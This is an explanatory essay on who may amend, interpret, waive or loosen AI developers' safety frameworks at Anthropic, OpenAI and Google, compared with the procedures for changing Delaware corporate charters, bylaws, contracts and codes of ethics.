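# Who may change an AI developer's safety policy, and by what procedure

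## Safety frameworks and what it means to amend one

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will check whether its most capable models could help cause a catastrophe, and what protections it will have ready if they could. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google a Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the research nonprofit that first proposed such policies, counted twelve companies with one, those three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so at least eight had not yet done so.

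METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had a passage on how the company would update the policy.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the people who apply them

Most of these policies make conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At High, OpenAI must have strong security during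 development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, it must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI's staff assess a model by running automated tests with warning scores chosen beforehand, and they report the results to an internal group. The group may ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It then makes what OpenAI describes as a holistic judgment, so no test score decides the outcome alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same process with "critical capability levels", and Google warns that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

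Several offices and bodies recur in these procedures. Each company has a board of directors, which oversees management, and a chief executive officer (CEO), who runs the company. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee who carries out the RSP, proposes updates to it and rules on what it means. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no equity in Anthropic. They hold rights to elect directors, and the board consults them on changes to the RSP. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework and advises the CEO on releases. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees release decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns.

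Most of what the companies promise in these documents binds them only as far as they choose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, opens by describing itself as a "voluntary framework". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used firmer wording, calling it a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, but the companies have tended to respond with a second document. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy California's statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.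 Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The statutory duty to comply applies most directly to the legal document, while a promise that appears only in the voluntary one lasts only as long as the company keeps it there and honors it.

### Amendment and its neighbors

An amendment is a change to the text of a framework by whoever has authority over that text. Anthropic amended the RSP eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Outsiders can follow these changes fairly easily because Anthropic keeps the old versions online, logs each change and usually posts a marked-up comparison.

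A rule can also stop applying without any change to its text. A school might forbid pupils to leave the grounds at lunch. If the governors delete that rule, that is an amendment. If a teacher decides that the playing field across the road counts as part of the grounds, that is interpretation. If the head lets one pupil go to the dentist, that is a waiver. The rule could also have included the words "unless the canteen is closed" from the start. In a safety framework, a passage like this is an adjustment clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards under stated conditions without amending the text.

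In the school these are easy to tell apart. In safety frameworks they often aren't, as the cases below show.

### Interpretation: the placeholder tests and the research threshold

Anthropic's public page of RSP updates (2026) includes a disclosure from October 2024, when the company released version 2.0. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four places where it had not followed the letter of the text. One concerned tests of autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Version 1 specified placeholder tasks, but staff later used different tests, which they thought better measured the policy's benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic conceded that the old text was ambiguous and that one could read it as also requiring a policy update.

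Depending on how the policy is read, the staff had either improved a test, as they were free to do, or made an amendment without following the procedure for one. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that the new tests were weaker. It matters for procedure that the people applying the rule decided which procedure they had to follow, and that Anthropic reported the question only in its own retrospective. Version 2.0 then removed the prespecified tests, so changing a test no longer needed an amendment on either reading. Anthropic explains in the change log that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

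The other three shortfalls were plainer breaches, or at best informal waivers. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, and in one domain did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. The new version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better.

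A newer case concerns the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider this threshold met if it determines that its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The company has reworded this passage twice since its February 2026 rewrite. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both times Anthropic clarified the passage by publicly amending it, which is about the best way to resolve an ambiguity.

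The argument continued after the rewording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had determined it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects of future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies the model, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this particular model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

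Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. The word "expect" in the policy supports that reading. Yet some duties in the RSP depend on a model having crossed the threshold. For instance, if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report (its periodic public account of the dangers its models pose) that covers that model. The text can be read either way on whether a determination about future models triggers this duty, and under the RSP the RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for the narrower question of whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model at all. If that is unclear, SAG makes the final decision.

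### Waiver: deciding not to apply the rule this time

None of the three companies uses the word "waiver" for a general power to set a rule aside, but each has something close to it.

Anthropic's version concerns the protections described in its Risk Reports. The company will either follow those descriptions or track notable deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so a deviation could begin and end before anyone outside the company learns of it. Anthropic adds that it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising risk, but it makes no such commitment about temporary ones.

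At OpenAI the power lies with the leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but the leadership makes the final decision. It can accept any remaining risk and can act without SAG's participation, though the board may reverse its decision. If SAG found the safeguards for a High model inadequate and the CEO released it anyway, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the CEO had waived the rule or had only interpreted "sufficiently minimize" differently. OpenAI has committed to publish its reasoning for major releases, and employees may ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, but the recommendation is not on the list of things OpenAI will make public.

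Google's exception is the narrowest. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached the threshold. That assumption is a sensible condition for an exception, but the weakness is that Google doesn't name the body that decides.

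### Adjustment clauses: loosening that the text already permits

The RSP has contained an adjustment clause from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how the clause broadened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself would help in the defense. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

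That is a large change, because the first condition describes something close to a war, while the second describes a competitor with weaker safeguards, which could appear in any year. The amendment relaxed no safeguard on the day it took effect, but it loosened the policy by letting the company do more later without another amendment. Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes, and this isn't among them.

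Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old RSP's commitments were conditional in principle. Many readers had taken the policy as a binding promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, and, in Williams and Freund's account, Anthropic failed to correct them. The old policy set out strong future safeguards, with a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower them if rivals lagged. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause and made this dependence on rivals central to the policy. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will go further if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

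The current text contains one firm check, which requires both the board and the LTBT to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. But the board need only consult the LTBT to amend the policy, so it could remove the trustees' veto over these decisions without their approval.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't institute comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards that it requires in that capability area, provided that it

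- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges publicly that it is making the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back that up.

These are real conditions, and the public acknowledgment is the most valuable because outsiders can check whether it happened. OpenAI itself judges whether the others are met. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new text, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework itself, developing one may be enough.

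The same document also contains a way around the clause. When SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A rival's carelessness can therefore lead SAG to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, and OpenAI need not announce an adjustment or show that it is still more protective than the rival.

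Google has gone further and made the comparison with other developers part of the standard. For each critical capability level, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model. A model can pass by reaching that level, or if Google "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. Google therefore only has to match other developers' security, whereas OpenAI would have to stay ahead of it, and Google doesn't have to announce that it has relied on the comparison. Google may also adjust the recommended levels if its understanding of the risks changes, and one of its examples is a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. Its reason is that strong security at one company does society little good if the other companies don't follow. That may well be right, but it still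 means that the security standard can fall because of what competitors do, without any change to the text of the framework.

### Why a strict amendment rule achieves little alone

A strict amendment rule, with no other controls, makes it more attractive for a developer to get around its safety framework without amending it. For example, a developer might require a unanimous board vote, the consent of independent trustees and three months of public notice for any amendment. Its CEO wants to release a model that may have crossed a threshold, but the required safeguards aren't ready. Amending the framework would be slow and embarrassing. The company could instead find that the model falls just short of the threshold, accept the remaining risk in this one case, or point to a rival whose safeguards are worse. Each of these takes fewer people and less time than an amendment, and most leave less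 for outsiders to see.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure runs this way. One of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0, as Williams and Freund report it, was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. The weeks before the rewrite fit that description well. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with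 a much higher one and dropped the commitment to write the case.

This doesn't look like bad faith. Anthropic itself disclosed the difficulty, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though it had found that the threshold didn't require an affirmative case. A strict amendment rule might have stopped version 3.0 in those weeks, but Anthropic would have kept making the same subjective judgment about each new model under the old text.

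Closing the other routes entirely would be a mistake, because tests go out of date and any policy for technology this new will contain ambiguities. Williams and Freund add that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. A framework that no one may interpret or waive would soon be full of such commitments. Guarding the other routes about as well as the amendment procedure is guarded is more promising. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment provides a little of this protection, as does the LTBT's veto over decisions that rely on comparisons with rivals.

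Interpretation of the policy has the weakest safeguards. Anthropic assigns it to the Responsible Scaling Officer and sets no general duty to publish the officer's interpretations. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right. In October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively. Its April and July 2026 changes to the research threshold were consistent with that intention, but no rule required them.

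## Who may propose, approve and block a change

The companies have rules for amendments, though some are very short, and Google's is one sentence. These rules are easier to understand if the power to amend is split into six smaller ones: proposing a change, drafting the words, giving advice before the decision, approving the change, blocking it, and only being told about it.

In a small company, the founder might hold the powers to propose, approve and block changes. Approving and blocking are the easiest to confuse. An amendment that needs board approval has no effect until the board acts, whereas one that the board may only reverse stays in force until the board acts. Directors are usually part-time and have much else to read, so it matters a great deal what happens when they don't act. The power to propose can also be used to block, because a person who controls which proposals reach the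 board can stop an idea by never submitting it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google distribute these powers as follows. OpenAI has two columns because it has two frameworks, each with its own rule. "Not stated" means the company's published rule doesn't assign the power, though the company may well assign it internally.

| Power | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
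|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | CEO and RSO | Not stated | SAG, five named officers, or executive leadership | Not stated |
| Draft | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the legal department oversees the process | Not stated |
| Give advice | LTBT | SAG | "Relevant internal stakeholders" | Not stated |
| Approve | Board | CEO or the CEO's designee | Not stated | Not stated; unnamed bodies "review" |
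| Block | Board, by withholding approval | Board, by reversing the decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Be told | The public, by the effective date | Not stated, though the SSC has general "visibility into processes" | For material updates, the SSC and the Irish subsidiary's board, and the public within 30 days | Not stated |

### Anthropic needs its board to agree

Anthropic has the clearest rule. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

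There is no exception for minor edits. Version 3.4 included corrections to typos and formatting, and on a plain reading even those needed the board's approval. Nobody at Anthropic can therefore avoid the board by calling a change minor.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already required the board to approve changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it described its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones.

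Anthropic's policy is less clear about who can start an amendment. "Proposed by the CEO and RSO" could mean that either may propose a change or that both must. The RSO's list of duties includes proposing updates "as needed" and doesn't mention the CEO. If both must agree, the CEO can stop an amendment that the RSO thinks necessary before the board sees it. That would matter most for an expensive tightening of the policy, where the two are most likely to disagree. Anthropic could settle this by adding a word or two.

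Nobody else has a formal right to propose a change, although outsiders do make suggestions. After version 3.0, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic fixed both in version 3.1 about five weeks later. This speaks well of the people running the process, but Anthropic was free to ignore the readers.

Anthropic's safety policy gave some employees no part in a decision that reduced their access to its Risk Reports. Before version 3.4 of the policy, the company had to share the unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason, which may be right, was that some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

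The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) but may disregard its advice. The rule sets no minimum time for the trustees to respond, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish what they said. Outsiders can see which words changed in version 3.4, but not how the directors voted or whether a trustee objected.

If Anthropic broke this procedure, someone might catch it in at least two ways. Staff can report noncompliance with the RSP anonymously and take the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. The outside reviewer of the company's procedures could also ask for evidence that the board approved each amendment and consulted the trustees. Both checks depend on Anthropic having named the people who must be involved. If a company hasn't named them, a reviewer can't check whether the right people were involved in an amendment.

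### OpenAI's CEO can amend the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through "the standard decision-making process". OpenAI doesn't define this phrase, but the only process that fits is the one it uses for releases, in which the CEO decides and the board may reverse the decision. So the CEO can almost certainly amend the framework without anyone else's vote.

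Even SAG's right to give advice is not secure, because the leadership can act without SAG. Amendments may be an exception, since OpenAI states without qualification that SAG reviews proposed changes. But SAG's recommendation then goes through a process that lets the leadership act without one. The rules could therefore be read to mean that SAG gives advice on an amendment only if the CEO waits for it.

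A decent reason for this design is that an advisory group that could stall a decision could also stall an urgent tightening, and OpenAI wants to be able to move quickly when a severe risk develops. But a rule could allow for that without letting the leadership skip the advice on every kind of change. For example, it could let the CEO tighten the text at once but require SAG's written view before any loosening.

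The board can do more than veto a change, because it can "mandate a revised course of action", which presumably includes ordering an amendment that the CEO doesn't want. To block or revise a change, though, the directors have to know about it. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, but the leadership has no stated duty to bring an amendment to the committee, before or after it takes effect.

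OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what can happen when nobody has the job of proposing an update. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would evolve the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, but its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 update.

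OpenAI said in August that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run of that type on hold, and imposed stricter isolation and monitoring on its research systems. Its practice had become stricter than its policy, which is much better than the reverse. But management can withdraw safeguards that exist only as management decisions without amending the policy or having SAG review the change. OpenAI also said that it intends to involve external organizations as its approach develops, but it didn't say whether they would propose changes, comment on drafts or only be told the result.

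### OpenAI's legal framework has many proposers and no named approver

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is much more specific about who may start a change. SAG may do so, as may

- the Head of Safety Systems,
- the Head of Preparedness,
- the Chief Information Security Officer,
- the Chief Compliance Officer,
- the General Counsel, and
- executive leadership.

OpenAI lets more people propose changes than Anthropic does. A safety manager at OpenAI who spots a gap can propose an amendment without the CEO's signature. Having many proposers also gives some protection against reorganizations. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Even if the post of Head of Preparedness did disappear, the other proposers would keep their rights.

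Under the heading "Update and approval process", OpenAI does not say who approves updates to its framework. The legal department oversees the process, working with "relevant internal stakeholders", and determines which updates are necessary to keep the framework adequate and state of the art. OpenAI then presents material updates to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". It must also publish these updates and its justifications for them within 30 days.

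"For oversight" could mean that the directors must agree to an update, that they may object to it, or only that they hear a presentation about it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the presentation comes before the update takes effect. If it comes afterwards, either body could at most ask for the old text to be restored. The rule doesn't require a presentation for updates that aren't material.

The legal department probably settles routine updates and the executive leadership settles contested ones, but that is a guess. OpenAI describes this document as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework for the purposes of the European code of practice, and the full version could well name an approver. But OpenAI presents the same document as its actual framework, rather than a summary, under California law.

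It makes sense to include the Irish subsidiary, because OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the company's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the code there, so its directors have their own reasons to care about the framework. In the United States, the responsible company is OpenAI OpCo LLC. The amendment rule gives that company's managers and directors no role in that capacity, although some of the officers who may propose changes presumably work there.

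### How OpenAI's two frameworks fit together

When OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new framework applies relevant parts of it to particular legal obligations. The two documents overlap heavily. For example, the new framework has three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The second matches the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and the third closely resembles its Critical threshold.

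OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its legal framework have separate amendment rules, so the CEO could raise the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework while the legal framework kept the old definition. This gives outsiders a modest protection, since anyone could compare the two texts and ask why they differ. The protection probably wouldn't last long, because OpenAI commits to keeping the legal framework up to date with its own policies and procedures as they relate to the California statute and the European code. The CEO's decision could therefore give the legal department a reason to update the legal framework too.

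OpenAI would not need to update the legal framework to change the details of how it governs releases. For those details, the legal framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the powers of SAG, the CEO and the board. If the CEO amended that appendix, the procedure to which the legal framework refers would change too.

The law can also lead a developer to publicly address a risk it had dropped from its voluntary framework. In April 2025, OpenAI moved risks from persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle them elsewhere. Thirteen months later, the public framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations included a category for harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and warns that this tier may change substantially.

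OpenAI doesn't say whether the legal framework or the Preparedness Framework prevails if they conflict. For a legal duty, the legal framework presumably prevails. The CEO can change or drop a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

### Google doesn't say who decides

Google first assesses whether its framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. It may then update its risk categories, capability levels, tests and safeguards. "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version along with the assessment.

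Google doesn't name these bodies. They could include the board of its parent company, Alphabet, a committee of executives, or a safety council inside Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops its models. "Review" is also ambiguous. In many companies, a body that reviews a document can send it back, so these bodies may have a veto in practice. In others, review means only that the document was on the agenda.

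Version 3.1 was the first to describe Google's internal governance. Google writes that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities across all levels of the organization, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but it doesn't publish who holds which responsibility. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favorable analysis of the update, calls the new section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For amendments, this criticism is if anything too mild, because an outsider who suspected that Google had bypassed its own procedure couldn't say which rule it had broken.

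In its policy's passage on updates, Google doesn't promise to publish new versions, but it has published four since May 2024. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page lists them, and the latest includes a summary of what changed. Google could commit to this practice with almost no extra work.

### The right to change the policy at any time

All of these documents include a unilateral-update clause, in which the company warns that it will or may change the text. Anthropic writes that it has "always intended for our RSP to be a living document". OpenAI also calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document" and says it "will be updated". Google is the most candid, writing, "We may change our approach over time as we gain experience and insights", and adding that it expects the framework to "evolve substantially".

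These clauses give the companies little new power, since a company can normally rewrite its own voluntary policy. They serve mainly as a warning not to treat the promises as permanent. They usually mention a respectable reason for change, such as new research or experience, but none limits the company to that reason. Anthropic could amend the RSP because it had learned something about biological risk or because a rival was about to overtake it, and the same people would have to agree in either case.

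The oddest clause is in OpenAI's legal framework, where OpenAI writes that it "will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change". Updating for new regulation is unremarkable, but updating for new processes means that when OpenAI changes what it does, it will revise the framework to match. That keeps the framework accurate, which is useful in a public disclosure, but a framework revised this way can't do much to restrain the company.

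Many readers missed these warnings. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post from the day of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". Its author, who was giving personal views and not Anthropic's, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to the policy.

Anthropic's earlier warnings that it might change its safety policy seem to have been much less memorable than its promises. It has now given investors a more prominent warning. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, the company told them in its amended prospectus of November 2 that it may rewrite the policy.

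### Commitments outside the protected text

An approval rule covers only the text of the document it applies to. Anthropic's board must approve every change to the RSP, but since version 2.0 the company has moved a lot of detail out of the RSP to places where it can change that detail without the board's approval. It moved the tests for dangerous capabilities first. Version 3.0 then added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

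Changes to those goals can affect the policy itself. For example, Anthropic planned to build an internal system that would find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, at least as well as the outsiders who earn rewards for finding them. A version of this goal also appears in the RSP, among the things Anthropic "will" do about models that can automate research. But according to a footnote, this part of the RSP only summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents. If Anthropic had weakened the goal in the Roadmap, it would also have weakened the commitment in the RSP without amending the RSP.

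Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company removed the goal on October 19 because it had completed it, nearly three months ahead of the target date. The original wording is still in a public archive, so anyone can compare the goal with the reported result. This kind of record makes up for some of the missing procedure.

Rules on publishing changes to a safety policy don't necessarily cover its companion documents. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new policy internally on how staff can report breaches of the RSP, and it posted the update publicly on March 24. The same delay in publishing a change to the RSP itself would have violated the RSP's amendment rule. The delay probably did little harm, because the change gave staff more ways to report.

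OpenAI and Google also leave important settings outside their frameworks. For each release, OpenAI chooses which safeguards to use and how effective each must be, and it warns that the framework's examples are not a definitive list. Google sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical capability levels, to warn that a model may soon reach one. If a model passes an alert threshold but Google judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant, Google may update the alert threshold.

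Such settings need to stay flexible, so a sensible compromise would be to let staff change them but require each change to be logged where the board can see it. Google doesn't say who may change an alert threshold, or whether anyone has to record the old one.

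## How hard other corporate documents are to change

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety framework in one meeting, as long as it has consulted the trustees. To judge how strict that is, it helps to look at the other rules a company keeps. Anthropic is a Delaware company, as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares to the public, confirms, and so are most large US companies. For a Delaware company, the ranking from hardest to easiest to change is roughly

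1. the certificate of incorporation, which needs the board and the stockholders,
2. contracts and bonds, which need the other side,
3. the bylaws, which usually need only the board,
4. the code of ethics, which boards usually approve and whose changes a listed company must announce, and
5. ordinary internal policies, such as rules on travel or passwords, which management can rewrite when it likes.

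### The charter

The certificate of incorporation, or charter, creates the company. It sets out the classes of shares and the company's purpose, and it can limit what the directors may do. To change it under Section 242 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment normally passes only if holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock support it. Finally, the company files the amendment with the state.

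Under this standard, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 60% of the shares vote and 80% of those are in favor, the amendment has the support of 48% of all shares and fails. The standard is easier to meet when one holder has most of the votes. At Anthropic, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote.

*DGCL Sec. 242*, in the open textbook H2O, explains that a charter amendment has to begin with the board, so nobody, including the stockholders, can force one on unwilling directors. If the original resolution allows it, the board can drop an amendment even after the stockholders have approved it.

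A class of shares gets a separate vote on any amendment that would make its own rights worse, so the common stockholders can't strip the preferred stockholders of a right by outnumbering them. A charter can also require a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes. Delaware law requires the same supermajority to change that clause, so a simple majority can't delete it and then do what it prevented.

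Some charter amendments are much easier. A company can usually change its name without a stockholder vote, and a listed company can usually change its number of authorized shares if more votes are cast for the change than against it. In a case before the Delaware Courts, a stockholder argued that the company's own charter still required a majority of all outstanding shares to change that number. The Delaware General Assembly can change the rules for amending even a charter, the hardest corporate document to change, and it has since weakened that kind of argument. Under its *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 1, 2026, common charter wording about a majority vote doesn't preserve the higher standard unless it expressly opts out of the lower one.

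### Bylaws

The bylaws contain the company's internal rules, such as how it calls meetings and elects directors. Section 109 of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives stockholders the power to amend them and lets the charter give directors the same power. Most charters do, according to the H2O textbook *DGCL Sec. 109*, and the board can then change a bylaw in one meeting. Stockholders keep their own power and can amend the bylaws without the board's agreement, but they need that agreement to amend the charter. The textbook warns that stockholders and directors may adopt conflicting bylaws.

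Delaware law limits what a bylaw can do. In 2008, a public employees' pension fund that held stock in the software company CA proposed a bylaw requiring the board to repay the reasonable expenses of stockholders who ran successful campaigns to elect directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* that stockholders could adopt a bylaw on this subject, but that this one was unlawful because it could force directors to pay even when their duties required them to refuse. The court distinguished bylaws that set a process for making decisions from bylaws that dictate the decisions.

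The fund wanted CA to include its proposal in the voting materials it sent to all stockholders. Federal Rule 14a-8 lets stockholders who meet certain conditions have their proposals included, which is far cheaper than running a separate campaign. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that on September 16 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, proposed abolishing the rule. Abolishing it would leave stockholders' legal power to amend bylaws in place but make that power more expensive to use.

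### Contracts and bonds

A company ordinarily can't change a contract without the other party's consent. For example, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes in Anthropic's public filings, which cover rent for Broadcom chips and carry 9% interest. Anthropic's directors couldn't lower that rate on their own, even by a unanimous vote.

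Contracts are hard to rank because the difficulty of changing one depends so much on the other party. Two friendly companies can rewrite a contract in an afternoon and may not have to tell anyone. When thousands of investors hold a bond, a majority can usually approve changes to its lesser terms. But for most publicly offered US corporate bonds, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects each holder's right to receive principal and interest on time. Changing that right without the holder's consent is harder than amending most charters.

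### The code of ethics

A code of ethics sets rules for how a company's own people behave. It resembles a safety framework more than the other documents do, because the company writes it for itself, publishes it and can rewrite it. Both share the weakness that senior people may be able to excuse themselves from the rules. In 1999, two years before the energy company Enron collapsed, its board set aside the code of conduct so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron.

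Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*§ 7264. Code of ethics for senior financial officers* in the U.S. Code) directed the SEC to require "immediate disclosure" whenever a company changes or waives its code of ethics for those officers. The SEC's rules extended this requirement to cover the chief executive.

The eCFR's *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics*, part of the disclosure rules in Regulation S-K, requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior financial officers and, if it doesn't, explain why. The code must be reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote honest conduct, accurate disclosure, obedience to the law, internal reporting of violations, and accountability. The rule was last amended in 2018. In November 2026, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* proposed changes to several neighboring items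 but didn't list this one.

A company that amends or waives its code of ethics for senior officers must report this within four business days under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important events between regular reports. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) starts the count on the next business day, so a company that amends its code on a Wednesday has until the following Tuesday. The company may post the news on its website instead of filing the form if it has told investors it will do so, and it needn't report purely technical edits. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Codes of Ethics for Senior Officers* explains that a company reporting a waiver must name the officer who received it.

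The SEC's rule also covers implicit waivers. If an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does not act within a reasonable time, the company has granted a waiver and must disclose it. Without this provision, a company could avoid disclosure by never making a formal decision.

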